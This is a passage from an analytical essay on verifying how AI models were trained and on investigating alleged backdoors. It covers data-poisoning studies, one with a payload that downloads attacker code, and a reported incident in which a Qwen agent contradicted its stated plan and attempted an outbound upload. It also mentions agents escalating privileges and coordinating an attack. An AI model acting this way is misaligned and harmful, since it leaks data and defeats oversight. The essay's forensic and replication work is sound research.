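(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101

Real computers keep more digits, but training involves a huge number of additions, and different processors group them differently. Each training step starts from the result of the last, so small differences can build up. Processors also differ in how they treat numbers very close to zero and how they generate random numbers.

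An auditor can allow for this by accepting a re-run that comes close enough to the saved checkpoint, but the effect of a small amount of poisoned data might then fall within the tolerance. If honest re-runs matched bit for bit, even one extra training document would normally change the checkpoint's hash.

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) got exactly matching results across three types of NVIDIA processor. They calculated at a higher precision than the model needed, rounded the intermediate results and gave the auditor information about how the original computer had rounded. Their largest model was a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. *Verde* (2025) describes RepOps, software that makes different processors do the operations in the same order. RepOps worked with only one processor at a time and quadrupled the training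 time of a small language model on some machines.

Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn used RepOps to train OPEN-1B on 400 billion tokens with 48 NVIDIA H100 processors. Anyone can re-run a training step on an NVIDIA, Apple or ordinary computer processor and should get the same result bit for bit. Training was about five times slower than with standard optimised software. Partly for that reason, they trained OPEN-1B on a tenth as much text as was used for the similar-sized OLMo 2 1B, and OPEN-1B did worse on most benchmarks.

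Repeating the whole run on a single H100 would take more than three and a half years, so Gensyn wants many people to check a few steps each. One H100 could check a random 1% in about two weeks. Auditors use Gensyn's own software, which the company calls proprietary, so the checks still require some trust. As with Thompson's compiler, repeating the checks with independently written software would be safer.

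Large developers have their own reasons to make training repeatable. When a run goes wrong, engineers want to repeat it exactly to find the fault. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues at the University of Michigan and TikTok's owner ByteDance look for errors by comparing runs bit by bit. According to *DASH* (2026), repeatable training is increasingly standard practice at companies, although it can reduce speed by up to 37.9%. DeepSeek reports that it developed software for training V4 repeatably with minimal loss of speed.

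This kind of repeatability usually requires the same type of hardware, but an auditor could rent it or use the developer's. If DeepSeek kept the necessary records, it might be able to let an inspector re-run part of V4's training without slowing its normal work much.

### Proofs that need no re-run

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could in principle use one to prove that a committed dataset and a stated method produced a particular checkpoint, while keeping the data secret. The auditor wouldn't have to repeat any training.

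Such a proof currently takes far too long to produce for a large model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Kaizen system takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an older image-recognition network. At that speed, OPEN-1B's 80,957 steps would take 2.3 years, and each of them involves far more calculation than a VGG-11 step.

Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by proving a finished model's score on a test. The developer commits to the checkpoint, the auditor chooses the test, and the developer proves the score. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Such a proof could be useful when a company keeps its model secret, but it adds little for an open-weight model, which anyone can test directly.

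A system called ZkAudit would be more useful in a backdoor dispute. As *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes it, the developer first commits to the data and parameters and proves that training on the data produced the parameters. Auditors can then ask questions about them, such as how many training examples contain "Larkspur", and get provably correct answers without seeing the examples. ZkAudit would face the same problem of scale, since it still needs a proof of the training.

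Even a perfect proof of training would not show that the data was harmless. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes such proofs for fine-tuning but warns that "verification of training is hollow without credible claims about the data".

### Honest records of poisoned data

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* shows that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor every model size tested, so the training data of a backdoored model might contain very little poison. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and random tokens. The backdoor therefore made the models produce gibberish, which is fairly harmless but easy to measure.

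The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. An auditor could re-run every step of that training, get a perfect match and still certify a backdoored model, because the re-run would use the same poisoned documents.

The researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues have since shown in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) that a backdoor can survive such training. They trained Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The payload was a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program.

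With the more effective of two triggers, the largest model (4 billion parameters) produced the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of prompts. The smallest (600 million) did so for 13.1%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks.

That attack used about 500,000 poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, using the weaker trigger, the largest model produced the command at least once for only 1.4% of prompts, down from 20%. They ran this test only once, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the result suggests that 250 documents may not be enough for a more complicated payload.

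Fine-tuning may need fewer poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with a payload that made an agent secretly use one of its tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, but many with 1,000 or more did. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. Near the threshold, it also depended on the random seed, and an auditor who checked only the loss curve in a training log would have seen nothing unusual.

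Training records are most useful after someone has found a trigger. An investigator who knows that the trigger is the word "Larkspur" can search even a very large dataset for it and see where each match came from. Without it, the investigator has to find a few hundred strange documents among hundreds of millions.

The records may also fail to show who planted the poison. Suppose the matches for "Larkspur" are 250 web pages that the developer's crawler collected. The developer may be a victim, or it may have put the pages online itself so that it could blame a stranger. The records would be accurate either way, so investigators would have to use ordinary detective work to find out who wrote the pages.

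Searching the training data wouldn't settle the allegations about Tibet or American defence contractors, because any large dataset has many innocent documents that mention them. The most likely explanation is that the political training caused the gap. The developers could test this by going back to a checkpoint from before that training, repeating the later stages without it and measuring the flaws again. If the gap disappeared, that would be good evidence for this explanation.

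### What developers disclose now

The developers facing these allegations publish very little of this information. In December 2025, Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published an index of how transparent AI companies are. CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* gives the company zero for explaining how it acquires data, naming its public datasets, describing its web crawling, identifying its licensed data and explaining how it processes data. Alibaba got only three points on the first 16 questions, which are all about data. One was for disclosing the amount of data and two were for describing its synthetic data.

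The standard was not high, since Stanford's example of an answer that would earn the point for data acquisition is two sentences long. Even a perfect score on these questions would not let anyone verify how a model was trained.

The answers about synthetic data are useful, though. Alibaba used its earlier Qwen2.5 models to generate trillions of tokens for training Qwen3, so an investigator tracing an odd behaviour in Qwen3 might also need the records for Qwen2.5.

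A few developers publish their training data and methods along with the model. Donaghy and colleagues list OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia as examples, and Inria also released Gaperon this way. If someone claimed to have found a trigger in one of these models, outsiders could search the training data without asking permission.

Outsiders can also experiment with the training itself. For part of the poisoning study, the researchers took a half-trained Pythia model and continued its training with poisoned documents added to the data. They could do this because Pythia's developers had published the code, the data and the full state of the training program at many points. Investigators could use the same approach to remove suspicious documents and see whether a trigger still developed. But except for OPEN-1B, these models have the rounding problem, so outsiders can't confirm that the published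 data produced exactly the published parameters.

### Inspection in private

Publishing these records could expose trade secrets and lead to copyright lawsuits, and somebody would have to pay for the storage and re-runs. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposed using proof-of-learning to check that a developer had used only specified data, but predicted that commercial concerns would make companies reluctant to share training logs.

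Using a trusted inspector could protect trade secrets fairly well. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could hand over only hashes, and let the inspector use the actual data and parameters on a secure computer cluster with no outside connection. The inspector could search the data, run the memorisation tests and re-run some segments of training there, then publish only the findings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a similar arrangement between rival countries, in a data centre that both trust.

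Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain showed that a Chinese company might accept close inspection to keep a large market. DeepSeek and Alibaba have less to gain from people who download their models for free, so they may not agree to inspection unless important buyers insist. Copyright is harder to deal with than trade secrets because a court might order the inspector to hand over what it had seen, so the inspector would probably need legal protection.

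The choice of inspector also matters. Many Americans would doubt a finding from a Chinese laboratory, and DeepSeek would have good reason not to give its data to an American agency. A laboratory in a third country, with observers from both sides, would be more credible. People who don't trust that laboratory would still have to rely on its word. This is the main reason to keep working on cryptographic proofs.

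The strongest checks also have to be set up before training begins. Once a run has finished, a developer can't derive its starting parameters from a hash of the data or save its intermediate states. For DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Coder, an inspector would have to rely on whatever logs and checkpoints the companies kept, and would find it hard to rule out that someone had edited them.

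## Independent replication, and the Qwen upload case of October 2026

Outsiders can repeat an accuser's test on a downloadable model without anyone's permission, though they may never see the developer's training records. Few have done so. CrowdStrike, Booz Allen and Hirundo each designed their own test, and no outside laboratory appears to have published an exact repeat of any of them. In October 2026, Cohere reported that an Alibaba model had tried to upload a file to Beijing. Cohere released a recording of the incident within hours, and a second company published experiments on it three days later, but nobody seems to have published the new runs needed to show how often the model does this.

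### A protocol for replication

The accuser, the developer and the laboratories repeating the test should settle the rules before anyone knows the result. The steps could go like this:

1. The accuser writes down the exact files, the trigger and the predicted effect, and publishes a hash of that statement.
2. The accuser hands over complete recordings of the original runs, called traces, with the token numbers, settings and network logs.
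3. At least two laboratories with no stake in the outcome run the original task from its beginning, as many times as the predicted rate requires.
4. They run the same task on several comparison models.
5. The developer receives specific questions and a deadline for answering them.
6. The laboratories publish their results on an agreed date, even if they found nothing.

The hash in the first step works as a seal:

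seal = SHA-256(statement ‖ random number)

The accuser later reveals the statement and the random number, and anyone can recompute the seal to check them. If the laboratories find no effect, the accuser can't claim to have meant a different phrase. Without the random number, a stranger could hash likely statements until one matched, since a trigger may be a single word. An accuser could still seal 40 predictions and reveal only the one that came true, so somebody has to keep a public count of the seals.

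Traces need token numbers because the same text can correspond to different sequences of tokens. Suppose a tokenizer has a single token for "://", and an investigator cuts a recorded web address just after the colon and asks the model to continue. The model receives a lone colon, which it would rarely have produced there, and the continuation may be strange for that reason alone. The recorded numbers show where each token ended, so a laboratory can avoid cutting the trace in the middle of one.

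Token numbers also help show that a trace is genuine. Anyone with the checkpoint can feed the trace back in and compute the probability the model gives each recorded token. In a genuine trace, most tokens should be fairly probable at the stated settings. A trace written by hand or taken from a different model should contain many more improbable ones. This check can't expose an accuser who ran the model a million times and published only the oddest result, so the accuser also has to state the number of runs.

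A laboratory has a stake in the result if it sells rival models or a product that removes the alleged problem. It should also say where its money and computing time come from. A good example is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which examined how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face that July. The investigators worked for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR took no payment from OpenAI but declared that it had used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. The report begins with a statement about what OpenAI had redacted. The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits, and made the last visit because they had pointed out gaps in the transcripts they had received.

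A laboratory testing an open-weight model needs much less from the developer, but it still depends on the accuser for complete traces. The accuser can give the laboratory ten phrases without revealing which one is the alleged trigger, so that expectations don't influence the grading. The main reason to use two laboratories is that one can make a simple mistake, such as using the wrong chat template.

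### Whom to warn, and when

Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software usually tell its maker privately, agree on a publication date, often about 90 days away, and publish once users can install a fix. This process, called coordinated disclosure, needs some changes for an open-weight model with a suspected backdoor.

The developer can publish a corrected checkpoint but can't fix the copies people have already downloaded or the models others have built from them. More than 113,000 models are derived from Qwen, according to a Hugging Face count that Bot Mutiny found in Cohere's post. The accuser should therefore also warn the platforms that distribute the files and the larger companies that host the model.

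Because the developer is also the suspect, it could quietly replace the checkpoint after learning of the claim. The accuser should save the files and publish their hashes before contacting the developer.

Publishing a working trigger is dangerous because anyone who can put text in front of an agent, for example on a web page it reads, could use it to set off the payload. But customers can't filter a phrase they don't know. A sensible compromise is to announce at once which files are affected and how to contain the payload, usually by cutting off network access. The laboratories and the developer get the trigger immediately, and everyone else gets it a few weeks later, once the laboratories have reported.

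A warning to users can therefore go out well before an accusation against the developer. Cohere had good reason to warn users quickly, since it had no secret phrase to protect and the precaution was easy, but it had less reason to hurry the part about Alibaba. The incident happened on a Friday, according to Сизов (2026), in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади*, and Cohere published the following Monday, which left too little time for an independent laboratory to repeat much.

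### What Cohere saw

Cohere published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* on 26 October. It had been running Qwen3.8-Flash-Next through CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark in which AI agents do the work of a security analyst. One task was to write a rule to detect an attack in which someone downloads a malicious script with curl, a command-line file-transfer program, and then runs it.

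Instead of writing the rule, the model listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had and read its settings for looking up internet addresses. It then used a curl command to try to upload a short test string to a storage bucket, a named container for files, on Alibaba's cloud in Beijing. According to Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, the model also checked whether the upload had worked. The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox had no connection to the outside.

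The upload command contained only the fixed string. Franzen (2026) pointed out in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that it did not include the folder listing or the network settings that the model had just collected. A spy would presumably have sent those. The sequence looks a bit like somebody checking that a connection works before using it, but equally like an ordinary programmer's test.

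Just before this, the model had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. Many people found this the most alarming part because it resembles lying. According to The Register, as Cornelißen relates, the reasoning also referred to an earlier conversation that had never taken place. A model continuing an imaginary conversation has already lost track of its task, so its stated plans are a poor guide to what it will do. A planted backdoor would also not necessarily produce this mismatch more often than an accident would. The contradiction is therefore very little evidence about intent, though it is a good reason not to monitor agents by their reasoning alone, as Cohere argued.

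Cohere put the rate at fewer than one in 100,000 requests to the model across its evaluations. At that rate, a service handling ten million agent requests a week could have up to 100 such attempts a week. When Cohere repeated the prompt, the model wrote a normal detection rule.

Cohere wrote that nobody outside the laboratory that trained the model could say whether the upload behaviour was intended or left over from training. According to Constantin, Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst said that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting". His claim goes beyond the evidence, which concerns one Qwen model.

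Cohere also has a more specific commercial interest than its general rivalry with Alibaba. Bot Mutiny notes that the test came from Cohere Cyber, a new security business, and that the post promotes Cohere's own models as auditable. Cohere also asked governments to state whether their restrictions on Chinese AI cover models running on government computers. None of this makes the trace false, but it is why someone other than Cohere should replicate the test.

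### How prefilling steers the result

To find out what had set off the upload, Cohere gave the model the beginning of its own recorded run, including part of a command, and had it write the rest. Cohere repeated this hundreds of times from each of several points in the run. The BAIT scanner uses the same technique, called prefilling, to look for payloads.

In 23% to 36% of these completions, the model wrote the address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to steal credentials, although it acknowledged that the behavior doesn't prove intent. The address is the same on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so it has no particular connection with Alibaba or Beijing. It also appears in much writing about cloud security, which was the subject of the task.

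Cohere then added the curl option that saves a download to disk. The share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share containing an address on Cohere's list of suspicious hosts rose from 0.5% to 23%. The most common of these hosts was an Alibaba service that relays files.

Most of the rise in suspicious hosts from 0.5% to 23% comes from the model writing more addresses of any kind, because a command to save a download has to include an address. If both percentages count all completions, suspicious hosts made up 0.5/4 = 12.5% of the addresses before the change and 23/92 = 25% after it. The 46-fold rise is therefore a 23-fold rise in addresses multiplied by a doubling of the suspicious share. The doubling is uncertain, since 0.5% of a few hundred completions is only one or two.

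Prefilling answers a different question from the one that a customer would ask. For a single attempt, the probability that matters is a product:

P(unrequested upload) = P(starts a command | task) × P(command is an upload | starts a command) × P(outside address | upload)

Suppose the middle factor is 1% and the last is 90%. If the model starts an unrequested command once in 1,000 tasks, an upload happens about once in 110,000 tasks. If it starts one in every ten tasks, an upload happens about once in 1,100. An experiment that supplies the upload command and records the address will get 90% in both cases, because supplying the command sets the first two factors to 1.

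Critics made this objection to Cohere, which replied that the original attempt had happened without any such help. That is true as far as anyone knows, and it means that prefilling can't explain away the incident itself. But the percentages from the prefilled tests say nothing about how often it recurs:

| Where the run starts | What it can measure | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| The task, with nothing supplied | How often the model attempts an unrequested upload | Cohere's overall rate, without the runs behind it |
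| Partway into a command | What kind of command the model goes on to write | Cohere and Check Point |
| Just before the address | Which addresses the model writes | Cohere and Check Point |

Prefilled tests are more useful when investigators give the same starting text to other models. BAIT's developers could interpret their scores because they had also scanned clean models. Cohere has published no such comparison. Franzen lists Meta's Llama and Muse Spark Open, OpenAI's gpt-oss, DeepSeek, Kimi and Cohere's own models as candidates for one. If an American model often completed half a curl command with an Amazon address, Qwen's preference for Alibaba's servers would look much less suspicious.

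Even then, the comparison isn't perfectly fair, because Qwen generated the starting text and other models might never have reached that point. A fairer comparison would also use starting text from each of the other models' own runs.

### The released trace and its critics

After developers asked for more evidence, Cohere released a trace, its token numbers and a script for repeating the prefilled test, which was much more than most accusers have offered. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a TechCrunch report, one initial sceptic who went through the material thought it was strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but found no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor or that the model was deliberately hiding anything.

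According to Cornelißen, critics complained that the release includes only one trace, which ends before the result of the upload command. They also objected that the script starts just before the address and never runs the commands it collects. The model produced an Alibaba host most often, but it also produced Amazon and Microsoft hosts and placeholders.

Several security practitioners thought the model was only testing its detection rule. One, posting on X as developing valhalla, wrote that running a harmless version of an attack is a normal way to get a baseline before checking whether a rule catches it. Another, Kostas, suggested that the model was checking what the activity would look like in the logs, and called the behavior possibly unsafe but not necessarily malicious.

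This explanation only partly fits. As Franzen objected, the task was about downloading and running a script, whereas the model tried to upload a string. The explanation also doesn't account for the distant address in Alibaba's cloud, since a test could have sent the string to the machine itself.

Training is a better explanation. Companies train models to act as agents by giving them thousands of practice tasks on simulated computers and rewarding success. Сизов explains that if Alibaba's simulators regularly saved files to Alibaba's cloud, a model could learn to save files there by default. Adam Karvonen, a researcher at Truthful AI, also guessed that the upload was a side effect of training. Eugene Cheah, an AI developer, asked whether people would be as suspicious if a future Cohere model learned from Cohere's infrastructure and wrote code pointing to it.

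This explanation is plausible and has some indirect support, but nobody has shown that Alibaba's simulators work this way. ROME, the Qwen-based agent that opened a hidden tunnel during training, also made network connections that its tasks didn't need. In a separate offline test, Cohere saw Qwen3.8-Flash-Next try to set up a disk in memory without the necessary permission. When that failed, it used a Linux feature to give itself administrator rights inside a private part of the system. The model seems to have used whatever would get the task done, and this behavior has nothing to do with Beijing.

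American models have also made unrequested connections. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an improvised message board, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how a benchmark scored their work.

### The bucket that wasn't there

On the day of the announcement, an X user posted a screenshot showing that the storage bucket named in the upload command didn't exist. Franzen sent his own request to the same address and got the same error. The bucket may have existed during Cohere's test, and its owner may have deleted it afterwards.

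If the bucket never existed, the upload would have failed even from a laptop with a normal internet connection, though the request would still have reached Alibaba's servers, which might have logged it. A missing bucket counts somewhat against a planned operation, since anyone who planted a backdoor would probably have set up somewhere to receive the stolen files. It is consistent with a name that the model made up, or one that it memorized from a training exercise whose temporary storage had since been removed.

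A made-up address can still be dangerous, because a stranger may be able to register a bucket name that nobody owns. Someone who worked out which made-up names a popular model tends to generate could create those buckets and wait for files to arrive, without any help from the model's developer.

Alibaba could answer most of these questions from its own records. It could say whether a bucket of that name ever existed, which account owned it, and whether any training environment saved files there. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reported that the company was not immediately available for comment. According to Cornelißen, Alibaba had still not answered requests from VentureBeat and The Register on 27 October, and no later public reply is known. The silence may mean little, because an innocent company could easily take more than a few days to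 trace an event this rare, or might prefer not to prolong the story.

### Check Point's 64 replays

Three days after Cohere's announcement, the security company Check Point published experiments with the released trace in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). The company replayed the moment of the upload 64 times, supplying everything up to and including the test string and leaving the model to write the destination. Wes reports that the replays produced 52 distinct hosts, some of which looked like local machines or weren't valid addresses.

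That is enough to put a limit on how often any one destination appeared. If there were 52 different hosts, each of the other 51 took up at least one replay. The most common host can therefore have appeared at most

64 − 51 = 13

times, or in 20% of the replays. Even allowing for chance, the model's underlying rate for any single host in that position is probably below about 31%.

Planted backdoors with a fixed command behave differently. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues made agents run an attacker's download command by rewriting fewer than ten MLP neurons. Each rewritten neuron forces one token of the command, so the download address is the same every time the attack works. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the full command appeared in at least 98.8% of test runs that contained the trigger. In Qwen3.6-27B, it appeared in 51% or 83.7%, depending on how many examples the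 researchers used to fit the neurons.

If Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had a fixed destination that came up 51% of the time, as in the weakest of these results, the chance of seeing it 13 times or fewer in 64 replays would be about one in two million. The comparison is slightly inexact because Zeng and colleagues counted complete runs, while Check Point started its replays partway through one. But those replays kept the recorded text up to that point, so any trigger in the original prompt should still have been present.

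The replays therefore count strongly against a backdoor that sends files to one predetermined place from this context. The trigger could still be something that Cohere's prompt didn't contain, in which case the upload would be a stray partial effect of it. The number of hosts can also be misleading. On Alibaba's cloud, the bucket's name is part of the host name, so the fifty-two hosts could in principle include many buckets controlled by one person. Counting the addresses by owner would be more informative.

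Still, a saboteur would seem to gain little from a backdoor that often sends stolen files to invalid addresses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that addresses this scattered appear in 90% of accidents and 10% of planted backdoors. The likelihood ratio for planting over accident is then 1/9. If this evidence is independent of the Beijing address, someone who thought an accident 10 times as likely as planting after hearing about that address should now think it about 90 times as likely.

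In a second experiment, Check Point started the replay earlier, where the model was checking which transfer programs were installed. Swapping the order of curl and a similar program, wget, in that check changed how often the model went on to write a curl network command. The result depends on a trivial detail of the supplied text, which is another reason not to treat prefilled percentages as fixed properties of the model.

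Both of Check Point's experiments begin after the model has started using a tool, a limit that Check Point acknowledged. They therefore concern the second and third factors in the product above. Cohere's and Alibaba's customers would most like to know the first factor, which is how often the model starts an unrequested command when it should be writing a detection rule.

### How many fresh runs it would take

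A laboratory needs about 300,000 independent fresh calls to have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 100,000, by the rule of three. Cohere described the rate as lower than one in 100,000, so the laboratory may need more. A laboratory that saw nothing in 1,000 runs of the task would learn very little about Cohere's figure, because it would have a 99% chance of seeing nothing even if the figure were right.

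Cohere's figure is rough. If it comes from a single event in about 100,000 calls, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 4 million to one in 18,000. Cohere could narrow this range by publishing the number of calls and events.

Comparing two models' upload rates takes more calls than observing a single upload attempt. Suppose Qwen attempts six uploads and another model attempts none in the same number of calls. If both models had the same underlying rate, all six attempts would come from the same model about 3% of the time, so six to nothing is the smallest such split that is convincing. If Qwen attempts an upload about once in 100,000 calls, the laboratory needs about 800,000 calls to each model for an 80% chance of seeing at least six attempts.

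The average rate over all of Cohere's evaluations may also be the wrong one to use. Suppose the detection task made up one call in 1,000, and every upload attempt came from it. The rate on that task would then be about one in 100, and 300 fresh runs would probably be enough to see an attempt. Cohere's one normal repeat of the prompt can't rule this out, because a single run without an attempt rules out only rates above 95%.

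A university could afford the computing. If a call takes 2,000 tokens and a rented server produces 5,000 tokens a second, 300,000 calls take about 33 hours, and 800,000 take less than four days. These speeds are guesses, but the work would still be affordable even if it took ten times as long.

Anyone with the checkpoint could begin usefully in an afternoon by feeding in Cohere's recorded tokens and measuring the probability that the model starts a command right after reasoning that it would use no tools. If that probability is one in three, the unusual event happened earlier, when the model began to imagine a previous conversation. If it is one in 100,000, the reasoning was unremarkable and the sampling software picked a very unlikely token.

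### A verdict on each claim

Most of the argument about this case ran several claims together. Separately, they stood like this in mid-November 2026:

| Claim | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour occurred | Very likely | Cohere released the trace, and its critics argue about what the trace means |
| It depends on a specific trigger | Unsubstantiated | Nobody has named a trigger, and the same prompt gave a normal answer the second time |
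| It comes from the model's parameters | Likely | Cohere ran the model itself, but has published no comparison with other models |
| It entered at an identifiable point | Unknown | Agent training is a plausible source, but only Alibaba has the records |
| Someone intended it | Unsubstantiated | Cohere doesn't claim this, and the scattered addresses count against it |

The first verdict could easily become "almost certain" if a second laboratory checked the probabilities of the recorded tokens. The verdict's wording also matters, because the attempt to upload a harmless string was blocked and no data left Cohere's sandbox.

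The third claim is less certain than it looks. The model wrote the command while running inside Cohere's software and working on a task about curl, just after reading files on the machine. Any of these circumstances might have contributed to the command. A laboratory could test this by swapping the model and the software in turn.

The allegation as most headlines presented it, that Alibaba's model secretly sends data to Beijing, should be judged "unsubstantiated" rather than "refuted as stated", because no one has run a test large enough to find an effect this rare. A formal verdict would also require the hashes of the files that Cohere ran.

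Customers should still block unapproved destinations, because an accidental upload can leak a company's files just as well as a planned one.

### The missing experiment

The missing experiment is a large set of runs by a laboratory outside Cohere and Alibaba, starting from the task itself with nothing prefilled. The laboratory would first run the original prompt 3,000 times, using Cohere's exact files, software and settings. If the upload never appeared, its rate on that prompt would be below about one in 1,000. The laboratory would then run the whole benchmark, with 800,000 calls to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and the same number to each of several other models, preferably including one of Cohere's.

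The models should work on a decoy network that answers requests as the real internet would but lets nothing out, because they might behave differently after a first connection fails. The laboratory has to record every attempted connection, including those the sandbox blocks, because Cohere noticed the original attempt only by looking at blocked calls. It should also define an unrequested upload beforehand, because some tasks may involve legitimate uploads.

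If the other models upload test strings about as often as Qwen, whether to Amazon or to their own makers' clouds, the case against Alibaba in particular would be weak. If only Qwen does it, and mostly on one kind of prompt, investigators would have a candidate trigger and could vary its wording piece by piece. If no model attempts an upload in 800,000 calls, investigators would first check Cohere's own test setup.
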